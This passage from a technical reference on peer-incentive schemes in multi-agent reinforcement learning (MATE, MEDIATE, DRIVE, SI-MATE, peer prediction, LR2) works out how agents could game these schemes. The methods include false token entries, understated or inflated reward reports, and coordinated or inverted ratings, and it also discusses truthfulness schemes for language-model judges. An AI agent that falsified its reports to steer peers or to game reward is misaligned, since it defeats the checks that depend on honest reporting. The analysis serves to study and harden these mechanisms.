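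A wider range of token sizes worked in Harvest, where tokens of 0.5, 1 and 2 gave the highest efficiency, equality and sustainability of all the methods tested. At 0.25, tokens were too small to compensate agents for holding back, so they picked greedily. At 4, most agents stopped pursuing apples because they got more reward from acknowledging one another for doing nothing. Phan and colleagues infer from the equality and sustainability scores that only agents with no neighbour in view kept picking greedily, since nobody could reward them for stopping. Peace is a poor guide to cooperation here because it was highest at 0.25 and 4, the two sizes at which agents shared the harvest least equally.

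### Unequal tokens

All agents in these tests used the same token. Altmann and colleagues then chose each agent's token separately in two-player Coin, from 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. The own-coin rate was highest when both agents used 1 or both used 2. It was lower when one used 1 and the other 2, and it kept falling as the gap grew. Agents that both used 0.25 did worst, but they still did better than naive learners.

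The one-step calculation can be extended to this case if each agent uses its own token for both requests and responses, as the paper's notation suggests. Suppose A's token is a, B's token is b, and B can take a coin of A's colour. If B leaves the coin, B receives A's request and A's acceptance, worth 2a in total. If B takes it, A sends no request, and A's response depends on b because B's request may compensate A.

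- If b is below 2, A rejects the request. B gets 1 − a, so leaving the coin is better by 3a − 1.
- If b is 2 or more, A accepts it. B gets 1 + a, so leaving the coin is better by only a − 1.

| Tokens of A and B | A's lead from restraint | B's lead from restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | +2 | +2 |
| 2 and 2 | +1 | +1 |
| 1 and 2 | +5 | 0 |
| 0.25 and 4 | +11 | −0.75 |
| 0.25 and 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

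With tokens of 1 and 2, B's token can keep A from complaining, and A's token is too small for A's thanks to matter to B, so B has no reason to hold back. Of the fifteen possible pairs, 0.25 and 0.25 is the only one in which both agents gain by taking each other's coins, and it was also the worst in the experiment. The calculation fails for 4 and 4. It gives both agents a lead of 3, but this pair was not among the most cooperative, perhaps because such large tokens outweigh the value of the coins.

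An agent with a much larger token can even teach its partner to give up coins of the partner's own colour. Suppose B's token is 4, A's is 0.25, and both are near a coin of A's colour that B expects to take. If A takes it, A gains 1, but B's expected return falls, so B sends no thanks and rejects A's request. A's shaped reward is then 1 − 4 = −3. If A lets B take the coin, A loses 2 but receives B's token, so its shaped reward is −2 + 4 = 2. A therefore learns to let B take the coin, although this lowers A's environmental reward by 3. Both agents report truthfully how they are doing, but B can influence A more by attaching a larger number to its messages, without lowering its own reward.

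Altmann and colleagues call the result a manipulative form of cooperation. But they measured only the joint own-coin rate, so the experiment doesn't show how much the agent with the larger token gained. Under the simple two-player Coin payoffs given earlier, a grabber facing a restrained partner averages 0.75 a step instead of 0.5, so a selfish agent would have reason to inflate its token.

### MEDIATE

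MEDIATE keeps MATE's two-phase exchange but replaces the designer's token with one that the agents work out and agree on. Each agent starts with a token of 0.1 and adjusts it after every training epoch of ten episodes. It averages its value estimates over each episode and takes the median of the ten averages. If V is this median and V′ the one from the previous epoch, the token changes by

0.1 × (V − V′)/V′ × |lowest reward so far|,

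and the agent sets it to zero if the result is negative. In Coin, where the lowest reward is −2, a rise in V from 5 to 6 adds 0.1 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.04. Because the formula uses a relative change, the token also grows when a negative estimate gets worse. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a fall from −20 to −24 adds 0.06.

Unequal tokens reduce cooperation, so the agents then average their tokens using additive secret sharing, a cryptographic method for computing a total without revealing the individual values. With four agents, it works as follows.

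1. Each agent splits its token into four random numbers that add up to it. A token of 1 might become 0.7, −1.2, 0.4 and 1.1.
2. It keeps one of these shares and sends one to each of the other three agents.
3. Each agent adds up the share it kept and the three it received, and sends everyone the sum.
4. The four sums together equal the sum of the four tokens, so dividing by four gives the average.

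A single share reveals nothing about the token it came from. In Harvest, where agents can't all reach each other, they tag the sums and pass them on over several time steps. (With only two agents the secrecy is empty, because each can subtract its own token from the total.)

In one version, called isolated, an agent uses the agreed average in its messages but keeps updating its own private token. In the other, called synchronised, the average replaces the private token before the next update. Altmann and colleagues compared both with AutoMATE, in which agents derive tokens in the same way but never agree on them, and with earlier methods. They ran each method eight times for 5,000 epochs. The table gives the final own-coin rate in Coin and the efficiency in six-agent Harvest. The small-reward version of Coin multiplies every reward by 0.1.

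| Method | Six-player Coin | Two-player Coin, small rewards | Six-agent Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEDIATE, synchronised | 0.50 ± 0.16 | 0.93 ± 0.08 | 1212 ± 20 |
| MEDIATE, isolated | 0.41 ± 0.16 | 0.97 ± 0.02 | 1232 ± 17 |
| AutoMATE | 0.18 ± 0.09 | 0.86 ± 0.08 | 1204 ± 35 |
| MATE, token of 1 | 0.39 ± 0.03 | 0.69 ± 0.01 | 1177 ± 20 |
| LIO | 0.17 ± 0.11 | 0.69 ± 0.10 | 1192 ± 20 |
| Gifting, budget | 0.16 ± 0.02 | 0.54 ± 0.03 | 1232 ± 23 |
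| Gifting, zero-sum | 0.16 ± 0.01 | 0.50 ± 0.01 | 1230 ± 20 |
| Naive learning | 0.16 ± 0.01 | 0.50 ± 0.01 | 1220 ± 25 |

The clearest evidence that agreement helps comes from six-player Coin, where AutoMATE did little better than naive learning but both versions of MEDIATE did much better. MEDIATE's advantage over a fixed token of 1 is less certain because the ranges overlap. Even at 0.50, agents of the wrong colour still collected half of the coins.

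MEDIATE did best in Coin with small rewards, but its starting token of 0.1 may explain part of this result. When all rewards are a tenth of their usual size, a token of 0.1 is equivalent to a token of 1 in ordinary Coin, which works well. The agents therefore began with a suitable amount and only had to stay near it. MATE with a fixed token of 0.1 would have been the right comparison, but the smallest nonzero fixed token tested was 0.25.

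In Harvest, budget gifting matched the better version of MEDIATE and naive learning was within the margin of error, so the game was too easy to show a difference between them. The token may also have barely changed, because the lowest reward in Harvest is a time penalty, given as 0.1 a step in Altmann and colleagues' preprint. Even doubling the value estimate would then add only 0.01 to the token.

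In the Prisoner's Dilemma and in ordinary Coin with two and four players, at least one of the two versions, synchronised or isolated, always did as well as MATE or better. The agreed tokens settled above 1 within the first 1,000 epochs. The version with the smaller final token did better each time, the synchronised one in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the isolated one in Coin.

### One false entry in the average

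A single agent can easily change the average. If four agents should each enter a token of 1 and one of them enters 5, the average becomes (1 + 1 + 1 + 5)/4 = 2. By the calculation for four-player Coin, a token of 2 no longer protects coins, as a token of 1 would. An entry of −3 would bring the average to zero and switch the scheme off. Honest agents never enter negative tokens, but nobody would notice this one because shares can be negative anyway.

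Secrecy prevents the other agents from detecting the lie, because they see only random shares and sums, which look the same whether one agent entered 5 or all four entered 2. An agent can also manipulate the result without falsifying its token. It can wait for the others' sums and then choose its own to produce any average it likes, or send different sums to different agents so that they end up with unequal tokens.

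A false entry does more lasting damage in the synchronised version than in the isolated one. Suppose one agent enters 5 in every epoch, leaving aside the small updates that agents make from their own value estimates. In the isolated version, the honest agents keep entering 1, so the average stays at 2. In the synchronised version, they adopt the average and enter it next time, so the average rises from 2 to 2.75, then to about 3.3, and eventually to 5, and the one agent that never adjusts sets the token for everyone. This more vulnerable version also had the highest average result in six-player Coin, the largest group.

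A selfish agent may have little reason to do this, because a token that stops protecting coins also stops protecting the agent's own. An honest mistake seems at least as likely. Altmann and colleagues say a central limitation of MEDIATE is that it depends on a robust value estimate, and a badly wrong estimate would affect the average in the same way as a lie.

Lost messages would do more damage to the average than to an ordinary MATE exchange. If the share of −1.2 in the earlier example is lost, four honest agents with tokens of 1 compute an average of (4 + 1.2)/4 = 1.3 instead of 1. Shares have to be large and random to hide the token well, so the error could be much larger than any real disagreement between agents. The recipients would have to notice the missing share and repeat the exchange.

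Others had already studied this kind of threat outside peer incentives. Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021), in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, examined attacks on agents that learn by reaching agreement with their neighbours. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2021) describes a possible defence, the trimmed mean, in which a recipient drops the H largest and H smallest values before averaging the rest. With H = 1, the values 1, 1, 1 and 5 give the correct average of 1.

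Trimming suits the choice of a token better than it suits the responses in MATE, where it would also discard a lone victim's rejection. Unless one agent honestly measures its rewards on a different scale, the group loses little by ignoring a lone extreme token, because a token, unlike a rejection, is not a complaint. But agents can only trim values they can see, and MEDIATE hides them. To trim values while keeping them secret, agents would need more elaborate cryptography, such as a proof that a hidden entry lies in an allowed range. Even then, an agent limited to entries between 0 and 2 could raise an average of 1 to 1.25.

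The agreed token has one advantage against dishonesty. Because everyone knows the amount, if an agent sends 4 when the group has settled on 1, recipients can detect the false amount and treat the message as a 1. They can't do this if every agent chooses its own token. Even with an agreed token, a recipient can't tell whether the sender should have sent thanks at all.

Altmann and colleagues tested none of these cases. They write that MEDIATE still needs tests with unreliable connections and defective agents, and in their preprint they add that tests with adversaries would help.

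### DRIVE

DRIVE removes the token altogether, since its agents exchange rewards and reward differences, as described earlier. An agent sends a request only if it passes the TD-based test. The average in a neighbour's response covers the current training epoch and includes only environmental rewards. Agent i then learns from

r̂ᵢ = rᵢ − min(r̄ᵢ − rⱼ) + min(r̄ⱼ − rᵢ),

where r̄ is an average, the first minimum runs over the neighbours j that sent i a request and the second over those that answered i's request. Either term is zero if there are no such neighbours.

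This formula swaps the payoffs of exploiter and victim, as mentioned earlier. If A defects and B cooperates, A reports T and B, whose average has fallen to S, answers S − T. A then learns from T + (S − T) = S, and B from S − (S − T) = T. Mutual cooperation still gives each agent R, and mutual defection still gives P. Altmann and colleagues conclude that cooperation is the dominant strategy, meaning it is better whatever the other agent does. It earns R instead of S against a cooperator, and T instead of P against a defector. The theorem holds for any payoffs with T > R > P > S and requires no parameter tuning.

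The swap is complete only once B has been exploited for some time. A's own reward cancels out of its shaped reward, since T + (r̄ − T) = r̄, so A learns from B's average. With the usual payoffs, B's average after steady cooperation is −1, so a single defection earns A −1, the same as cooperating. A's reward for defecting falls towards −3 only as repeated exploitation lowers B's average. Altmann and colleagues chose the average so that one lucky or unlucky step doesn't trigger a large transfer. They also considered comparing both agents' averages, which would be steadier but slower to react.

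An appendix extends the theorem to a network in which every agent plays a separate Prisoner's Dilemma with each neighbour. The proof assumes that each pair also runs its own exchange. The algorithm in the experiments instead combines all neighbours through the two minima, so the proof does not cover it directly.

### When everyone's rewards change

Altmann and colleagues designed DRIVE for games whose rewards change during training, for example because demand shifts or sensors wear out. They model a change as r′ = cr + b, where c > 0. Both c and b can change between epochs but are the same for all agents.

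Such a change preserves the order of the four payoffs, so the game remains a Prisoner's Dilemma. DRIVE's responses are differences between rewards, so b cancels and the responses scale by c, as the game's payoff differences do. MATE's token is fixed, but the smallest token that secures cooperation is multiplied by c, so any given token becomes too small if c is large enough.

For longer games such as Coin and Harvest, the proof also requires the agents to normalise their returns by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation after each epoch. This removes c and b from the returns an agent learns from. It also makes naive learners unaffected by such changes, though they still fail to cooperate.

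The experiments used four schedules over 4,000 epochs, with 20 runs per method.

| Schedule | Factor applied to rewards | Effect on DRIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Linear increase | From 1 to 5 | None of significance |
| Exponential decay | From 1 to about 0.02 | None of significance |
| Stepwise increase | From 10 to 13 | None of significance |
| Damped cosine | Swings between a shrinking maximum and zero | Occasional dips, followed by quick recovery |

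The dips under the damped cosine came when the factor was close to zero, where cooperation and defection earn almost the same, so there is briefly no dilemma. MATE, with its fixed token of 1, withstood only the linear increase in Harvest. In every other case its cooperation deteriorated significantly, sometimes below that of naive learning, and didn't recover from the dips. LIO coped with all four schedules in four-player Coin but not in the other games.

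The earlier calculation for four-player Coin predicts MATE's failures. A token of 1 works there as long as it is worth more than 0.5 and less than 2 in the game's original units. The linear increase doubles rewards by epoch 1,000, which lowers the token's value to 0.5. The exponential decay halves rewards by about epoch 700, which raises the token's value to 2. Under the stepwise increase, the token is worth 0.1 from the start.

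All four schedules mainly test scaling. The only constant added to the rewards was 0.001, in the damped cosine schedule, so the claim that DRIVE is also immune to shifts rests on the proof.

### A false reward in a DRIVE request

The proof requires the same change to reach every agent. Scaling all the numbers together preserves the comparisons between agents, but a wrong report from one agent distorts them, even if that agent is honest. For example, if A's sensor fails and reads 3 points too low, A honestly reports −3 instead of 0 when it exploits B. B then receives no compensation, just as if A had lied, so immunity to changing rewards doesn't imply immunity to dishonesty.

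The paper's discussion of dishonesty covers requests sent after a failed test and responses with a false difference. It doesn't consider a request that states a false reward. The following derivation is original to this reference. Suppose A exploits B, whose average is S, and A reports m instead of T. B answers S − m, so

- A learns from T + (S − m), and
- B learns from S − (S − m) = m.

B's shaped reward is whatever A claims to have earned. A's shaped reward is B's average plus the amount A concealed. The results below use T = 0, R = −1, P = −2 and S = −3.

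| A's report after exploiting B | A's shaped reward | B's shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (honest) | −3 | 0 |
| −1 | −2 | −1 |
| −2 | −1 | −2 |
| −3, the victim's payoff | 0 | −3 |
| −5 | +2 | −5 |
| No request | 0 | −3 |

An exploiter that reports S keeps T, just as it would if it sent no report. Reporting less than S gives it a higher shaped reward than silence, because B's response then becomes a bonus. Small errors do no harm, because as long as A reports more than −2, A still earns more by cooperating with B, and B still earns more by cooperating with a defecting A. A false report does harm only if it hides at least 2 of the 3 points that separate the exploiter from its victim.

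Honest neighbours can't correct a false request, however many there are. If A understates its reward by d, every truthful answer rises by d, and so does the smallest one. The earlier condition, that one complying neighbour is enough to penalise a defector that sends its requests, therefore holds only if those requests are honest in both amount and timing. Altmann and colleagues estimate that DRIVE stays effective above a compliance rate "often close to a simple majority in practice", but they have no experiment to support this, and the estimate can't hold for agents that falsify their own requests.

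Understating a reward is still a poor strategy for a selfish agent. A's shaped reward affects only its learning, not its earnings from the game, and the lie removes the compensation that keeps B cooperating while A exploits it. A does better by reporting T truthfully and ignoring B's response when it learns. A then earns 0 a round from the game while B earns −3, but B learns from a shaped reward of 0. Defecting would give B −2, so B favors cooperation by a margin of 2. In MATE with a token of 1, that margin is zero. Because DRIVE compensates victims more generously, an agent that reports honestly and ignores the responses can exploit them more easily.

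Overstating a reward gives an agent more control in larger groups. A recipient uses the smallest difference, which comes from the neighbour with the largest reported reward, so one inflated request overrides all the honest ones. In Coin, an agent could report a reward of 10 whenever its neighbours leave every coin alone, and nothing otherwise. The neighbours would learn to leave even their own coins, and the liar would only have to ignore the large penalties it receives in response. MATE limits this control because a request is worth at most x. DRIVE has no such limit, and adding one would be difficult because a bound that fits the current rewards may be wrong after they change.

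Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that DRIVE relies on truthful communication. For future work, they suggest random audits, redundant ways of combining messages, consensus systems and identifiable agents. An audit would need an independent record of the rewards an agent received. In Coin, where everyone can see who reaches a coin, the other agents could check a reported reward of 10 against the maximum of 1, but in most applications they would not know each other's reward functions.

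### SI-MATE

Mizuno and colleagues make the amounts flexible in a different way. In SI-MATE (Social Influence-based MATE), agents share their improvement signals, the TD residuals that MATE keeps private. Each agent adds up its own and its neighbours' signals and compares the sum with the previous step's. It acts on the change only if it has just received a positive reward.

- If the sum has risen or stayed the same, the agent sends its neighbours a request equal to the increase.
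- If the sum has fallen, it deducts twice the fall from its own reward.

The rest of the exchange follows MATE, except that acceptances add nothing to the requester's reward. Rejections still reduce it. Suppose all signals in four-player Coin were 0 in the previous step. An agent that takes another's coin produces signals of 1, −2, 0 and 0, which sum to −1, so it penalises itself by 2 and learns from a reward of 1 − 2 = −1. An agent that takes its own coin produces a sum of 1 and keeps its reward of 1. Doing nothing earns 0 and triggers no requests, so agents can't earn reward just by acknowledging one another, as they can in MATE with a large token.

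Mizuno and colleagues ran each of four methods five times in four-player Coin. SI-MATE was 50% more efficient than MATE with a token of 1 and slightly more efficient than MATE with a token of 1.5. It also learned to cooperate sooner. Agents with adjustable tokens but no self-imposed penalty failed to learn cooperation.

The scheme depends on signals more than MATE does, but no trial included false ones. If any agent reports 1 too much after the theft in the example, the sum is 0 instead of −1 and the thief keeps its gain. If an agent reports −L whenever a particular neighbour takes a coin of the neighbour's own colour, that neighbour's sum becomes 1 − L. For L above 1, the neighbour then learns from 1 + 2(1 − L), which is negative once L exceeds 1.5. A single liar can therefore teach an honest collector to leave its own coins, and the protocol does not limit L. A constant exaggeration has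 no effect after the first step, because it cancels when the agent compares the two sums.

An agent can also skip the deduction, and its neighbours can't check because the deduction happens inside the agent's own learning algorithm. The closest evidence comes from the trials in which all four agents went without the deduction. No one has tested whether three honest agents would keep cooperating with one that skips it.

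## Paying raters for honest reports

The schemes described so far do not reward agents for accurate reports. An agent has reason to be honest only if honesty leads the recipient to act in ways that benefit the agent, as it does in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not always in Coin. Peer prediction, which economists developed for surveys and online reviews, rewards accuracy directly. It compares each rater's report with another rater's report on the same event, so it can be used when nobody can check the truth.

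In the examples below, which are original to this reference, two raters watch other agents and report whether each one cooperated. The agents cooperate half the time. Each rater sees the action correctly 90% of the time, and the raters make mistakes independently, so they see the same thing in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases.

### Why agreement is not enough

If a system pays two raters 1 each whenever their reports agree, they earn an average of 0.82 per case by reporting honestly, but 1 by always saying "cooperated".

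Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed the original peer prediction method in 2005. It treats each report as a forecast of what the other rater will say (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016, *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*). In the example, a report of "cooperated" becomes a forecast that the other rater has an 82% chance of saying "cooperated", and a report of "defected" lowers that forecast to 18%. The system scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule, a formula that pays a forecaster most, on average, for stating its true belief.

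Under one such formula, the Brier rule, a rater earns 0.94 if the other rater's report matches theirs and loses 0.34 if not. Two honest raters average 0.70 each. If one switches to always saying "cooperated", that rater's average falls to 0.30, so neither gains by giving up honesty alone. But if both always say "cooperated", each earns 0.94, and again neither gains by switching alone.

Kong and colleagues show how to change the payments so that honesty pays more than any other equilibrium when there are two possible observations. They also describe an experiment on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, in which people told the truth more often for a flat fee than for peer prediction payments. But the task took almost no effort, and nobody had told the participants that honesty was an equilibrium.

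### Subtracting chance agreement

If the raters report on several cases, there is a simpler remedy. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, analyse a rule that Dasgupta and Ghosh introduced in 2013. For each shared case, both raters earn

(1 if their reports on the shared case agree) − (1 if their reports on two unrelated cases agree).

Suppose both raters report on cases A, B and C. The system might choose A as the shared case and compare rater 1's report on B with rater 2's report on C. It chooses at random, and the raters must not know the choice in advance. The table gives the average payments in this example.

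| Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Agreement on a shared case | Agreement across unrelated cases | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Always "cooperated" | Honest | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always "cooperated" | Always "cooperated" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Inverts what it sees | Honest | 0.18 | 0.50 | −0.32 |
| Inverts what it sees | Inverts what it sees | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

Honesty is a truthful equilibrium if neither rater can earn more by reporting differently while the other stays honest. Informed truthfulness, a stronger property, requires that no pair of strategies pays more than joint honesty, and that every pair in which a rater ignores what it sees pays strictly less. The rule has both properties in this example.

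If all the raters invert their reports, they still earn as much as they would by reporting honestly. Shnayder and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since the raters would have to coordinate and would gain nothing by it. If the reports served as peer incentives, though, inversion would penalize cooperators and reward defectors.

Ratings with more than two values need a more general rule. If two people grade essays from one to five, they often give neighbouring grades, so they can agree more often by merging two grades into one. The simple rule prevents this if, when one rater sees a grade, the other is less likely to give any different grade. In a set of 325,523 peer assessments from online courses, this condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more.

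The Correlated Agreement mechanism of Shnayder and colleagues restores informed truthfulness by counting two different grades as agreement if they occur together more often than chance would predict. The designer has to know which pairs of grades occur together this often, or estimate them from many cases. PED-DQN's ratings, which can take any value, would need something like this.

### Selective silence

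Raters can also earn payments while hiding part of what they see. Suppose rater 1 reports only the cooperation it sees, while rater 2 reports honestly on every case. Rater 2's report matches rater 1's 82% of the time on the same case and half the time on an unrelated case. Rater 1 still earns 0.32 per report, but it reports on only half its cases, so it earns 0.16 per assigned case. Hiding defection therefore halves rater 1's income if the system adds up the payments, but doesn't reduce it if the system pays the average per report.

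Average pay does more harm when cooperation is common. If agents cooperate 90% of the time, much of the raters' agreement is due to chance, and an honest rater earns only 0.12 per report. A rater that reports only the defections it sees earns 0.32 per report, although its total pay is still half that of an honest rater. Raters trained on average pay would thus learn to withhold approval.

If both raters report cooperation but stay silent about defection, every report is the same and both earn zero. The system could instead count silence as a report of defection. These raters would then earn the full 0.32 per case, since their silence would be informative. But a lost report of cooperation would count as a false report of defection. Losing 10% of one rater's messages would lower both raters' pay to 0.29 and expose some cooperators to undeserved penalties.

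### Raters that learn

An equilibrium describes raters with settled habits, whereas learning agents change how they report. Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, study two raters who report on a long series of cases. In round t, a rater that reports xₜ while the other reports yₜ earns

(1 if xₜ = yₜ) − (1 if xₜ = yₜ₋₁).

The previous case serves as the unrelated one, so the average payments are the same as in the table. In every round, a rater chooses to report honestly, report the opposite, always say "cooperated" or always say "defected".

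A competent learner won't necessarily learn to report honestly. A common standard of competence is having no regret, which means that in the long run a learner's average payment is no lower than its best single option would have earned against the same reports from the other rater. Suppose both raters always say "cooperated". After the first round they earn nothing, and neither would have earned anything from the other three options, because a report that never changes agrees equally well with every case. So neither has any regret. Feng and colleagues prove that for any payment rule that looks back a fixed number of rounds, there are no-regret algorithms with which both raters ignore what they see.

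A narrower class of algorithms does converge. These algorithms keep a running total of what each option would have earned and choose using only those totals. They must treat the four options alike, never favor an option with a lower total over one with a higher total, and choose an option almost every time once its lead is large. The class includes versions of two standard methods with fixed settings, multiplicative weights and follow the perturbed leader.

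The totals favour honesty. Always saying "cooperated" gains 1 when the other rater switches to "cooperated" and loses 1 when it switches back, so its total stays between −1 and 1. The same is true of always saying "defected". The totals for honesty and inversion are exact opposites. If one rater is honest and the other inverts, each loses 0.32 a round in the example until one of them changes. Once both are honest or both invert, the total for that option grows by 0.32 a round, and they become increasingly likely to stay with it.

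Whether the raters settle on honest or inverted reports depends on early luck, and both count as success under the theorem. Feng and colleagues point out that knowing which observation is more common could distinguish the two, but this fails when agents cooperate exactly half the time.

The revised paper fixes a flaw in the published proof by requiring that, as one option's lead grows, the chance of choosing another option shrinks fast enough. Without this condition, the proof shows that the probability of the raters choosing the same informative option approaches 1, but not that they ever stop switching.

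The theorem's other assumptions are hard to meet in a learning group:

- **Full feedback.** A rater has to know what every option would have earned, so it must see the other rater's reports.
- **Fixed probabilities.** The cases must be independent and come from an unchanging distribution, but the cooperation rate changes while the rated agents learn.
- **Frequent agreement.** Both raters seeing cooperation, and both seeing defection, must each be more likely than either kind of disagreement. With 90% accuracy, this holds only while the cooperation rate is between 10% and 90%.

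Successive cases may also be related. If the raters watch one agent that repeats its last action 90% of the time, honest reports match the other rater's previous report 76% of the time, and the pay for honest reporting falls from 0.32 to 0.06.

Feng and colleagues also simulated several algorithms, with 400 runs of 800 rounds each. They measured how early the two raters in a pair settled on their final options, provided that both ended on the same one. Less random exploration sometimes made raters settle sooner. But the measure includes pairs that settled on the same uninformative option, and an error in the code produced observations that violate the frequent-agreement assumption. The revised paper therefore presents the simulations only as illustrations, and they do not show that raters learned to be honest.

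### Peer prediction in machine learning

Recent applications mostly concern language models that judge answers. In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), several models judge whether an answer is correct and are rewarded based on how their judgments compare. The researchers report that this improved factual accuracy by more than 10% over existing methods. They also prove that the judges converge to honesty, but they keep each judge's policy close to a reference policy, such as honest reporting, so the result offers little reassurance about raters that start out dishonest.

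Under their payment rule, a lone inverter also earns as much as an honest judge, instead of the −0.32 it earned under the simple rule in the earlier example. The system divides the cases into two halves, counts in each half how often two judges gave each pair of reports, and multiplies the determinants of the two tables of counts. The inverter reverses the sign of both determinants, which leaves the product unchanged.

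*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. Under its first theorem, honesty is the equilibrium with the highest reward if all participants start with the same beliefs about how likely different observations are. A second theorem relaxes this assumption for a large and diverse pool of participants.

*Truthful Self-Play* (Ohsawa, 2021) adds peer prediction to multi-agent reinforcement learning. Each agent sees part of the environment and tells the others what it knows. The sender of a message earns a bonus based on how well the message predicts the recipient's action. The system subtracts averages so that the bonuses sum to zero, which leaves the group's total reward unchanged.

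Ohsawa uses a two-player guessing game to show why a player might lie. Both players earn c if both guess a hidden bit correctly, but if only one is right, that player earns 1 and the other loses 1. When c is below 1, a player that knows the bit gains by misleading a partner that doesn't. The convergence theorem therefore requires the bonus to have enough weight to exceed any gain from lying.

In a traffic game with 20 cars, the bonuses lowered the average cost from 216 to 133. But Ohsawa ran each method only three times, and the standard deviation without bonuses was 132. The agents also shared one set of network weights, so no agent could learn to lie while the others stayed honest. Their messages described the environment and did not rate anyone's cooperation. A limited search found no work from 2025 or 2026 that adds peer prediction payments to multi-agent reinforcement learning in social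 dilemmas.

### Raters with a stake in the outcome

Shnayder and colleagues assume that a report affects its sender only through the payment it earns. They explicitly exclude a reviewer who misreports a restaurant's quality to bring it more customers. Peer incentives break this assumption by design, because a rating is meant to change the behaviour of an agent whose actions affect the rater.

A rater who lies must therefore lose more in payments than the lie gains. Suppose a rater sees cooperation but reports defection, and the resulting change in the rated agent's behaviour is eventually worth 1 to the rater, the value of a coin. The table applies the payment rule for successive cases, assuming that the cases are unrelated and accuracy is 90%. The last column shows how many times larger the payments must be to make this lie unprofitable.

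| Cooperation rate | Honest pay per case | Cost of the false report | Payments must be larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 0.12 | 0.14 | 7.1 |
| 99% | 0.013 | 0.014 | 70 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | No factor is enough |

The protection weakens as cooperation spreads. If everyone cooperates, reports differ only because of the raters' mistakes, which are independent, so an honest report agrees with the other rater's no more often than chance. A rater then loses no expected payment by falsely accusing a cooperator. Larger payments would compensate for a while, but scaling them by 70 would make single payments range from −70 to 70 in a game where a coin is worth 1, and a rater would have trouble learning from the coin rewards.

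Two witnesses may also be hard to find. The Prisoner's Dilemma has only two players, so nobody else can confirm a rating. Four-player Coin has bystanders, but only the collector and the coin's owner know whether the collector took its own coin or another agent's.

Comparing raters' reports about themselves, as MATE and PED-DQN would require, can even penalize honest raters. Suppose half of all collected coins are thefts, each theft harms one of the three other agents at random, and two of those three report whether they were harmed. The same theft never harms both raters, so their honest reports agree less often in shared cases (67%) than in unrelated ones (72%). Honest raters therefore lose 0.06 per case, while a rater that always reports no harm loses nothing. The Correlated Agreement mechanism would reward the disagreement instead, but honest raters would still earn only 0.06 per case.

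Harvest is more promising, since several agents can watch a neighbour strip a patch. But agents with similar views may make the same mistakes, and the system would pay them for agreeing.

Raters who coordinate can earn more than honest ones. Suppose half the cases concern the raters' own team, and both raters report every teammate as cooperating and every outsider as defecting. They agree on every shared case and on half of the unrelated pairs, so each earns 0.50 per case instead of 0.32, plus whatever their team gains from the bias. Informed truthfulness does not rule this out, because it covers only strategies based on what the raters see of the action itself.

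Shnayder and colleagues cite this coordination as a known limitation and mention a proposal to check a random fraction of the reports against the truth. In Coin, this check would need access to the coins' colours. Kong and colleagues summarise work by Jurca and Faltings, who designed payments that make it harder for raters to coordinate before they see their cases. When raters can coordinate after seeing their cases, several equilibria always remain.

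Someone has to collect the reports, choose which cases to compare and make the payments, but MATE and PED-DQN have no such administrator. The payments also have to matter to the raters. Shnayder and colleagues note that points or course credit can replace money if their value to the rater rises in proportion to the amount. A number added to an agent's shaped reward may not qualify, because it is a learning signal rather than a payoff. A selfish agent can leave the payments out of its training and lie without penalty.

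Payments in real resources, such as apples, would be harder to ignore. But two honest raters earn more than zero on average, so the administrator would have to supply the resources or collect them from the agents. The rated agent could still refuse to learn from honest ratings.

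## Learned reputation, and cooperation without reports

An agent can refuse to learn from the ratings it receives, but it can't stop other agents from acting on them. If ratings build up into a reputation that third parties can see, an agent that cheats one partner may lose the cooperation of the next. That loss lowers its environmental reward, so the agent can't avoid it by changing its own learning algorithm. In COOPER, reputation affects an agent only through how others treat it, whereas LR2 and Gossip Agents also include it in the agent's own shaped reward. In a different approach, agents do without reports and estimate for themselves how their peers are doing.

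### LR2

Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, place 400 agents on a grid where each has four neighbours. In every step an agent cooperates or defects, and plays the same action against all four in a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 1 and P = 0. It then rates each neighbour from 0 (bad) to 1 (good). An agent's reputation g is a running average of its neighbours' ratings, and the agent learns from

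r̂ = r × [β + (1 − β)g].

An agent with a reputation of 1 keeps its whole reward, and one with a reputation of 0 keeps only the fraction β.

LR2 (Learning with Reputation Reward) gives each agent one policy for acting and another for rating. The rating policy learns much as LIO's incentive function does, from how its ratings change the rater's own payoff. The rater compares its payoff from each neighbour with its average payoff from all of them. (The printed formula sums these differences over all neighbours, which always gives zero, so the program presumably uses each difference separately.) The rater also receives a penalty, with weight μ, when its rating of a neighbour differs from the ratings others give that neighbour.

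No rule tells agents what deserves a good rating, so a self-serving rating doesn't violate the protocol. The ratings still came to reflect how agents behaved. At the end of training, cooperators had an average reputation of about 0.75 even in the hardest game tested, while defectors were below 0.1. The penalty for disagreement can't fully explain this, because raters can also avoid it by giving everyone the same rating. Unlike the better payment rules for honest reports, it doesn't subtract the agreement expected by chance. A small weight of μ = 0.2 worked best, and with T = 1.37 the largest weight gave the worst result.

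With T = 1.3 and S = −0.3, 98% of actions were cooperative. Cooperation was zero among agents that could see reputations but whose rewards did not depend on them. In a milder game, with T = 1.1 and S = −0.1, seeing reputations was enough for 95% cooperation.

Ren and colleagues also tested agents that ignore their reputation and learn from environmental reward alone. The results for full participation match those they report for β = 0.6, so they apparently used that setting for this test.

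| T | All comply, β = 0.5 | All comply, β = 0.6 | 10% ignore reputation | 30% ignore reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
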